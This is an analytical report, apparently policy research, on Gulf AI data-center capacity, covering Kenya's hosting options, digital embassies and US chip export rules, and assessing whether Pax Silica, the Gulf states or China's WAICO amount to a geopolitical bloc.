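| US government | Yes, within hours through the model maker | Yes, within hours through the model maker or Microsoft | Only slowly, through chips, spare parts and updates |
| Model maker | Yes | Yes | No, once Kenya has the files |
| Cloud operator | Core42 | Microsoft | Kenya's own staff or contractor |
| Host government | UAE | South Africa | Kenya |
| Iran | Yes, by attacking the site | No | No |
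| Cable failure | Yes | Yes | Only for users outside Kenya |
| Kenyan power cut | Users only | Users only | The whole service |

The South African option also involves two foreign governments, so double dependence is not unique to the Gulf. The Gulf option adds the risk from Iran and relies on an operator whose access to chips has an end date. But the Gulf option has an advantage if Microsoft's South African sites are short of AI chips. They may be, as Agbeyangi and Lukose write that such chips are still scarce in most of Africa.

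With a local site, Kenya would also depend on fewer licenses. When the Commerce Department formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it replaced the worldwide license requirement with narrower ones, according to Holland & Knight. The narrower rules do not name Kenya, so a Kenyan buyer could probably import a rack of GB300s without a license. Renting in Abu Dhabi would expose the tax authority to a licensing risk that it would not have at home.

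### Digital embassies

The UAE's answer to customers who worry about foreign control is the "digital embassy", which keeps a government's data abroad under that government's own law. Estonia has had one in Luxembourg since 2019. A data center there stores copies of Estonia's core government databases, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's consent, according to EnterpriseAM. The Estonian state would still have its records if an attack destroyed the computers in Tallinn.

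G42 announced a version of the data embassy for AI at Davos in January 2026. The host and guest governments first sign an agreement on whose law applies. Core42 then uses a system called Greenshield to control logins, data handling and the records kept for auditors. G42 (2026) compares sovereignty under this arrangement to "a flag that travels with a workload". Saudi Arabia drafted a law on data embassies in 2025, with options ranging from full autonomy for the guest country to a mixed system in which Saudi courts would assist foreign ones. It had not enacted the law by January 2026, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026).

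The Estonian example applies to only part of what G42 is offering. Estonia stores a backup, which needs ordinary servers and is useful even if nobody touches it for years. A G42 customer would run AI models every day, which takes American chips and often American models. An agreement between Kenya and the UAE could stop an Emirati court from ordering access to Kenyan data, but it could not stop the US government from sending a letter to OpenAI, or protect Kenya if Core42's engineers lost access to software updates.

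Host countries also have reasons to hesitate. The consultant Jesse Marks told EnterpriseAM that it is "a big ask" to run sensitive work on another country's territory while barring that country from seeing it. The host bears the risk that the guest is doing something illegal or dangerous, and it may become a target for the guest's enemies. Yasir Atalan of CSIS expects governments to want reciprocity before they move official data. The Gulf states want digital embassies of their own because they learned from war that they need copies of their data abroad, but none has one yet. Marks thinks simpler emergency arrangements will come first.

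The November rule makes it harder for data centers to promise secrecy, because American suppliers now have to ask them about their customers, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If Core42 promised a foreign government that nobody would see what the government ran, it might struggle to satisfy its chip suppliers. Before signing, a customer should ask exactly what information the operator will pass on to American companies or officials.

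### Other ways to get the same computing

A government considering renting Gulf capacity can also buy directly from American companies. In July 2025, President Trump ordered a program to promote such sales, the American AI Exports Program, which officials have since renamed the American SI Exports Program. The Commerce Department asked groups of companies to offer complete packages, from chips and data systems to models, security and AI applications. It received 78 applications, according to the department's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). On November 16, 2026, it chose the first 33 groups, led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM.

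American diplomats will present these packages to foreign buyers as a menu. A chosen group gets faster export license reviews and priority referrals for federal financing (Stan 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). It doesn't get a customer, so an analyst should count the 33 packages as offers, not exports. A second phase opened to applications on November 30 for companies that want support for a single deal and don't cover every layer.

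No Chinese company can take part in the American AI Exports Program, and its packages must exclude Chinese technology from every important layer, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026). Companies from other countries can join a group led by an American company, so G42 could in principle be a member. But K2 Think would probably not qualify, because its developers built it on Alibaba's Qwen. A customer that wants Chinese models would have to get them separately.

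For a poor country, financing may matter more than the technology on offer. ADEX offers the technology and the loan together, so a finance ministry doesn't have to arrange them separately. The American program refers buyers to a lender. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge Washington to treat the program as economic statecraft rather than a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If Washington followed that advice and backed the packages with cheap loans, the Gulf's offer would lose much of its appeal. In Vietnam, the US Trade and Development Agency is already paying for a feasibility study of a large AI campus that would compete with G42's.

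Chinese companies can offer strong models and cloud services, but they have few AI chips to spare for export.

Governments pay the least attention to small domestic sites, perhaps because they are less impressive to announce at a summit. The $5 million rack of GB300s that can run a leading open-weight model needs about 165 kW with cooling, a tiny fraction of the power demand that stopped Ruto's plans. Kenya's grid is also fairly stable by African standards, though the country would still need engineers, spare parts and a second site for emergencies. Private builders also miss deadlines. Airtel delayed the launch of its $150 million data center outside Nairobi from early 2027 to July, according to Telecompaper's *Airtel Kenya pushes Nxtra data centre launch in Tatu City*, though that delay is short compared with the Olkaria project's.

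### Wider access or another gatekeeper

The case for the Gulf starts with how little computing power most countries have. Africa has 0.6 percent of the world's data center capacity, and only 5 percent of African businesses say they have the affordable AI they need, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026). Many countries are too small to fill a large site or too poor to borrow for one. If the UAE builds for several of them at once, each can rent a share and avoid the cost of power plants. CSIS calls the Gulf an "AI gateway to the Global South" and thinks it can bring American technology to places where China has had the advantage. A country with no other source of computing power is better off with a service that could be interrupted than with none.

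The case against the gateway is that Emirati officials could use it to favor friendly governments, and a customer that had built its services around Core42 would find it hard to refuse their requests. The Kenyan talks also weaken the claim that Gulf companies will serve countries that others neglect, since G42 and Microsoft wanted the kind of guarantee that poor governments are least able to give.

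Both cases depend on what the customer wants to avoid. G42 competes with Amazon and Microsoft on price, so a country that fears high prices has good reason to invite an offer from it. But G42 runs on American chips and often American models, so it offers little protection from American pressure. A country that fears another cut-off like the one in June 2026 would do better to keep an open-weight model on its own servers and use Abu Dhabi for work that can wait.

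## Deciding whether a bloc has formed

If Kenya's tax authority rented American models from Core42 in Abu Dhabi, the deal would link three countries, but Kenya and the United States would have made no commitments to each other. Such ties can multiply without producing a bloc. Journalists often use the word anyway. The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026) described Pax Silica, a group on AI supply chains, as a "US-led bloc" when the UAE joined. Whether that is accurate depends on what the members have agreed to do.

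### Four tests

1. Do the members follow common rules? Look for a text that tells every member what to do, and for someone who checks. Similar national laws don't count, because each government can change its own.
2. Do outsiders miss a benefit? Compare members with non-members that are otherwise alike.
3. Do the members owe each other anything, apart from what each owes the strongest one?
4. What would a member lose by leaving, if its relations with the strongest member stayed the same?

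The European Union passes all four tests. Its members apply the same market rules, outsiders face a common tariff, one member can take another to court, and Britain lost its free access to the market when it left. OPEC, the oil exporters' group, does worse. It sets production quotas, but a higher oil price also helps exporters that never joined. A state that leaves, as the UAE did in 2026 after nearly 60 years, keeps that benefit and can pump as much as it likes.

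The third test separates a bloc from a set of bilateral deals with one supplier. Ten countries make 45 pairs. If one country supplies the other nine, it and each buyer have a reason to cooperate, but the other 36 pairs may have no ties. An analyst should therefore look for promises within those 36 pairs. If Washington stopped chip shipments to Qatar, the other members of a bloc would have to respond, while countries that had only their own contracts with the supplier could carry on as before.

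A shared chip supplier is very weak evidence of an alliance. The UAE and Japan both run their AI on Nvidia chips, but so do many Chinese companies, and the US government has approved further sales to them.

The Makkah Joint Defense Agreement, which Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Turkey signed in August 2026, is closer to a real obligation. It treats an armed attack on one as an attack on all, according to Arab News' *The Makkah Agreement* (2026). Even a promise that strong should be compared with what the parties do. Saudi Arabia already had a defense pact with Pakistan when the war with Iran began, and it asked for help. Pakistan sent about 8,000 troops and 16 aircraft, but The Jerusalem Post reports that the aircraft stayed where they were while Iran hit Saudi refineries. Some of the Pakistani and Saudi sources behind the troop figures described the mission as mainly advice and training.

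### What the Pax Silica members signed

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, critical minerals, energy and other things AI needs. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration at the launch, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. Qatar signed on January 12, 2026, and the UAE two days later.

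The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page long and consists almost entirely of shared beliefs and intentions, which the signatories "affirm", "recognize", "encourage" and "seek". The closest thing to a promise is that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The declaration doesn't define a trusted partner, and it contains no budget, voting rule, deadline or penalty. It also has no procedure for leaving, though this matters little because the signatories have promised nothing specific.

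European governments examined the legal force of the Pax Silica declaration before they agreed to take part. The European Commission told them that it is "not legally binding" and leaves the EU's own export controls and investment screening untouched, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. The Commission also wanted Washington to confirm that Europe could buy advanced chips without restrictions. It based that request on a separate EU-US statement from August 2025, which suggests it didn't expect membership to secure the chips.

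Pax Silica's membership has grown quickly, and reports disagree on its size. ITIF counted 25 signatories of the declaration by August 2026, while 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunities. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) called Pax Silica a "treaty" and put its membership at 35. But according to the same article, Bahrain signed the statement without having been admitted to the group, so the two lists cannot be the same. ABC Color's *Paraguay se une a Pax Silica, la alianza de EE.UU* (2026) reported that Paraguay joined in October, which brings the total to at least 26 if no country has left.

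The June statement has somewhat more content than the founding declaration. Its signatories favor light regulation of AI and agreed to explore exporting packages of AI technology together, though a government could again fulfill that commitment by holding a meeting.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On November 15, 2026, the seven founders of Pax Silica and three other members, India, Qatar and the UAE, signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. Well over half of the members, including those in the European Union, did not sign, so the two Gulf states belong to a smaller circle within the group.

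The ten signatories agreed on two definitions, according to the full text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). "Sensitive technologies" are those whose theft or transfer would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the participants. "Critical infrastructure" covers the ports, transport, energy, communications and digital platforms that AI supply chains rely on. The signatories declared that protecting both is "a shared endeavor" and agreed to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five groups, on innovation policy, AI use in key sectors, supply chains, "safe harbors" for supply chain security, and AI security.

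Common rules usually start with a common definition, so this is more than the group had before. But the signatories promised to cooperate on enforcing their "respective" policies, so each still writes its own. The text doesn't name China or say what a member must do if another member comes under economic pressure. It also doesn't say who decides which companies are hostile actors. Alibaba's data centers in Dubai could be critical infrastructure under foreign influence or an ordinary business, depending on who applies the definition.

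Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "exclusive groupings" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). When Pax Silica began, the State Department said it was not meant to isolate any country (VOA, 2026, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*). Both governments have reasons to describe the group as they do, so the benefits members receive are better evidence of whether it is a bloc.

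### Whether membership brings chips

If Pax Silica were a bloc, its members should get American chips on better terms than similar outsiders. The public record does not show that pattern.

| Country | Position in late 2026 | American chip terms |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Pax Silica member | No license needed for listed recipients |
| Qatar | Pax Silica member | Up to 300,000 chips agreed, licenses still to come |
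| Singapore | Pax Silica founder | New license requirement in November 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | Not a member | Up to 35,000 chips for Humain, under license |
| Kenya | Founder of a Chinese-led AI organization | Probably no license needed for a small purchase |

Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration and came under the new license requirement almost immediately, while Kenya, which joined China's organization, seems to face lighter rules. The requirement probably depends on the risk of smuggling, and a big trading port is a more obvious smuggling route than Nairobi.

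The best evidence that a bloc has formed is the timing of Qatar's chip deal, which came about a week after Qatar signed in San Francisco. Israel, another signatory, was in line for chips at the same time. The chips could be a reward for signing, but both deals had been under discussion since at least March, and Washington wanted investment in return from the countries it favored.

Members may get other advantages. When the UAE joined, Minister of State Saeed Al Hajeri said the country would be able to speed up American security reviews of its investments. A fast track open only to members would meet the second test. However, the US Treasury had announced plans for a fast track for trusted foreign investors in May 2025, months before Pax Silica existed, so access to it may not depend on membership.

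Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) point out that Pax Silica has no licensing requirements yet. That makes the group easy to join, but it also leaves the group with no permission of its own to give or withhold.

Leaving Pax Silica would probably hurt the UAE, because Washington would see it as disloyal and might reconsider the status that US export law gives G42 and the American companies. But any such penalty would come from Washington. If American officials didn't mind, the UAE would lose little more than its seat in working groups that don't yet have a program. Pax Silica therefore fails the tests on mutual obligations and losses from leaving, though it has made a start on common rules. There is little evidence on the remaining test, whether outsiders miss a benefit.

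The *Pax Silica Declaration* encourages members to deal with each other as well as with Washington. Al Hajeri said in January that the UAE would soon announce an AI investment deal with South Korea. A steady flow of such deals among the 36 pairs of members that don't include the United States would make the group more than a set of American partners. One investment deal isn't enough to show this, because Emirati funds invest in many countries that belong to no such group.

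### The six Gulf states

Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman already form a bloc for some purposes. As members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), they have a customs union, linked electricity grids and a joint defense agreement, but they have pursued AI separately.

| State | Pax Silica | Founder of the Chinese-led AI organization | Main national AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
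| UAE | Joined January 14, 2026 | No | G42 |
| Qatar | Joined January 12, 2026 | No | QAI |
| Saudi Arabia | No accession reported | No | Humain |
| Bahrain | Signed only the June statement | No | None comparable |
| Oman | No accession reported | Yes | None comparable |
| Kuwait | No accession reported | No | None |

Saudi Arabia is often mistaken for a member of Pax Silica. In January 2026 Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, said talks with Riyadh were in the "early stages". Saudi Arabia was still missing from the June membership list in The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026), and it did not sign in San Francisco.

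Saudi Arabia's decision to stay out of the declaration is weak evidence that it is moving away from Washington. Chatham House's *Saudi Arabia still views the US as its main strategic partner* (2026) describes joint Saudi-American airstrikes on July 28 against Iran-aligned groups in Iraq. Saudi Arabia depends on American chips as much as the UAE does, and Humain has pledged to avoid Huawei. Saudi rulers may think the declaration offers little that they can't get by talking to Washington directly.

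The Gulf states share very little of what an AI bloc would need. The United States approves chip exports for a named recipient in a named country, so G42 can't pass its spare chips to Humain without Washington's permission. Their linked grids can carry some electricity between states in an emergency, but each state plans power plants for its own sites. Saudi Arabia drafted its own law on data embassies while G42 was preparing a competing offer. A foreign government that wants to keep data in the Gulf therefore has to choose between national systems.

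Gulf companies also compete for the same customers. Humain is planning a data center for xAI, which could instead build in the UAE and bring in chips without a license. Amazon runs sites in the UAE and Bahrain and works with Humain in Saudi Arabia. These American companies can push the monarchies to compete on price and speed, which a Gulf bloc would exist partly to prevent. No public report describes the Gulf states agreeing on common terms for foreign tenants or buying chips together.

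Politics has moved in the same direction. *The US Saudi nuclear deal*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, describes the UAE as siding decisively with the United States and Israel against Iran while other countries in the region hedge. In August, Saudi Arabia made a new mutual defense agreement with Pakistan and Turkey rather than with its neighbors. The UAE's departure from OPEC removed one of the main subjects Abu Dhabi and Riyadh had to agree on.

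### The organization in Shanghai

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it on July 16, 2026, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Some articles still describe it as a proposal. The founders include China, Russia, Brazil, Pakistan, Indonesia, South Africa and, according to Times of Oman's *Oman signs agreement to become founding member of Global AI Cooperation Organisation* (2026), Oman. No other Gulf monarchy appears in the list of founders in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, but that is a car and technology site, so a government list would be better evidence. Other states may also have joined since.

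WAICO has a firmer legal shape than Pax Silica. Its founders created an independent intergovernmental organization with a headquarters in Shanghai, according to WAM's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organisation* (2026). Its stated aims are broad, including international cooperation on AI and making the technology "beneficial, safe and fair". No public report mentions chips or cheaper cloud services reserved for members, or a duty to help another member under pressure. WAICO could therefore fail most of the four tests despite having a headquarters and a founding agreement.

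Oman's signature therefore shows an interest in good relations with China, and perhaps in having a say on AI standards, but it doesn't show that Oman has chosen Chinese technology. The *Pax Silica Declaration* doesn't forbid members from joining WAICO. None of the Pax Silica participants that VOA and ABC Color name is a WAICO founder, so two camps may be forming. If a Gulf state joined both, that would be good evidence that they are not mutually exclusive.

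Gulf states have shown the same caution toward BRICS, a wider group that includes China, Russia, India and Brazil. The UAE joined in 2024. Saudi Arabia was also invited but held off formally joining to protect its ties with Washington, according to Reuters' *Saudi Arabia sits on fence over BRICS*, which seems to date from 2025. The UAE has since fought a war on the American side while in a group with China, so BRICS membership clearly leaves it a lot of freedom.

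### Testing "We are not hedging"

Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador to Washington, made the strongest claim that a Gulf state has chosen a side. "The UAE is all in on American tech," he said in Washington in May 2026. "We are not hedging" (UAE Embassy, *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*, 2026). He described the UAE's decisions to join Pax Silica and leave OPEC as the same kind of choice, and spoke of a "new club" built on AI and trusted partnerships.

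An ambassador's job is to reassure the host government, so the statement is weak evidence until one compares it with what the UAE buys, which agreements it signs and what it refuses. Hedging here means keeping a second supplier in case the first fails.

The UAE's conduct on hardware and defense supports him. Its large projects use American chips, and Emirati buyers showed no interest in the Ascend chips Huawei offered in 2025. In February 2026 G42 proposed replacing occasional audits with a system that would let officials continuously see where its American chips are and who is using them. In July the US military announced Task Force Talon Synapse, a joint American-Emirati unit in Abu Dhabi for military uses of AI (The National, *UAE's diverse energy mix and US partnerships will bolster AI goals*, 2026). A state keeping its options open would hesitate to give a foreign army and foreign inspectors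 this much access.

In software and cloud services, however, the UAE has ties to China. In November 2026 Dubai's Chamber of Digital Economy signed a memorandum with Alibaba Cloud to train companies in using AI agents and to give startups technology credits and computing, according to WAM's *Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy signs MoU with Alibaba Cloud* (2026). Less than two weeks after the announcement, the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration. An Emirati delegation of AI specialists had also visited Beijing and Shanghai in October, Xinhua reported. K2 Think, which Emirati officials offer to other countries, is built on a Chinese model.

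Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A memorandum doesn't oblige anyone to buy anything, and a chamber of commerce serves companies that also trade with other countries. Sultan Al Jaber, who runs the oil company ADNOC, praised four decades of partnership with China in China Daily's *A partnership through thick and thin* (2026), but he has a commercial reason to speak well of a large customer. Alibaba's working data centers and the Chinese model inside K2 Think are stronger evidence, because Emirati organizations already depend on them to some degree.

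Al Otaiba's statement is therefore close to the truth for advanced chips and defense, but wrong about the country's technology as a whole. Experts the Stimson Center interviewed think the UAE does hedge, because the United States can keep sea lanes open but can't by itself ensure the UAE's long-term economic success. That reasoning applies more to trade than to AI chips, where China has little to sell. It's hard to tell how loyal the UAE would stay on chips if Huawei had plenty of good ones to export.

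### Three outcomes and their signs

**A US-centered bloc with Gulf spokes.** In this outcome, American companies would supply the chips and run the largest sites, and Washington would set common rules for the members. Helberg wants American-led systems to become "the global default" (remarks published by the Hudson Institute). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, thinks that selling chips to the UAE was a turning point in making American technology a dominant standard, according to Combs (2026), in *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*. Sacks also argued that Iran would not be bombing Emirati data centers if they served China. That argument is weak because the sites Iran hit belonged to Amazon, and the attack is not evidence of who rents computers from G42.

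The operators at Stargate UAE and the American licenses are good evidence of ties between Washington and individual states. The evidence for a bloc is much weaker, because Saudi Arabia is outside Pax Silica and the members have no obligations to one another. Washington has also been an unreliable leader. In the second half of November alone, it tightened the rules for a founding member and threatened to tax American data centers abroad, including those in member countries.

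**Gulf states buying from both sides.** CSIS, whose analysts think Saudi Arabia and the UAE still hedge, comes closest to expecting this outcome. Aramco and Abu Dhabi already use Chinese models, Alibaba has data centers in Dubai, and Oman has joined WAICO while Microsoft and Amazon serve its neighbors. For chips, though, buying from both sides is mostly a bargaining position, so the Gulf states are more likely to run a mixture of American, Chinese and local models on American hardware.

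**A Gulf pole with its own customers.** The Gulf would become a third center of AI, selling computing on its own terms to countries in Africa and Asia. In a Saudi newspaper column, *Riyadh pioneering the OPEC+ of AI*, bin Saud (2026) makes the case for Riyadh, arguing that electricity has replaced chips as the main shortage and that this favors energy exporters. He cites International Energy Agency figures showing that the world's data centers now use more than 500 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year and will use about 1,000 TWh by 2030.

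Those figures allow a rough check of the comparison with OPEC. Running at full load all year, the computers at the finished Abu Dhabi campus would use about 44 TWh, and Humain's, at the planned 6 GW, would use about 53 TWh. With 18 percent more for cooling, the two come to about 114 TWh, or 11 percent of the 2030 total, though Humain doesn't expect to reach 6 GW until 2034. OPEC's members produce roughly a third of the world's oil and own it, whereas Humain needs a foreign license for every advanced chip. The caption under the column's photograph, which calls Saudi computing power "insulated from international fluctuations", is therefore wrong.

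The Gulf has money, power and ambition, and G42's planned network of sites in several countries is the start of a customer base. But no foreign government is known to run an essential service on that network. Gulf companies are also competing for those customers separately, so an Emirati or Saudi pole is easier to imagine than a Gulf one.

| Outcome | Signs that would confirm it | Signs that would count against it |
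|---|---|---|
| US-centered bloc | A Pax Silica working group issues a binding rule; membership alone removes a license requirement; other members adopt G42's chip tracking; Saudi Arabia joins | The working groups produce only statements by May 2027; Washington lets G42's status lapse |
| Buying from both sides | Tens of thousands of Huawei chips arrive in the Gulf; a ministry moves an essential service to a Chinese cloud; the UAE or Saudi Arabia joins WAICO | Washington makes buyers of its chips give up Chinese models, and they comply |
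| Gulf pole | The six states adopt one law for foreign data; two national companies share a site or buy chips together; a foreign ministry depends on Gulf computers every day | Humain, G42 and QAI keep bidding against each other for the same tenants |

The May 2027 date comes from the San Francisco meeting, where participants discussed what the proposed groups could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). The most telling sign before then may be whether another member adopts G42's tracking system. If Japan or India required it in its own data centers, two members would for the first time share a rule that isn't only in American law. G42 would benefit commercially, so a press release from Abu Dhabi about "interest" from other members wouldn't be enough evidence.

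As of early December 2026, the evidence suggests that Gulf states have separate ties to the United States but have not formed an American bloc. The UAE is closest to the first outcome, while Oman's signature in Shanghai and Saudi Arabia's distance from Pax Silica fit the second better. A single label for "the Gulf" would hide that difference, so each state needs its own row in the table of memberships, which an analyst should update whenever a state signs a new agreement.
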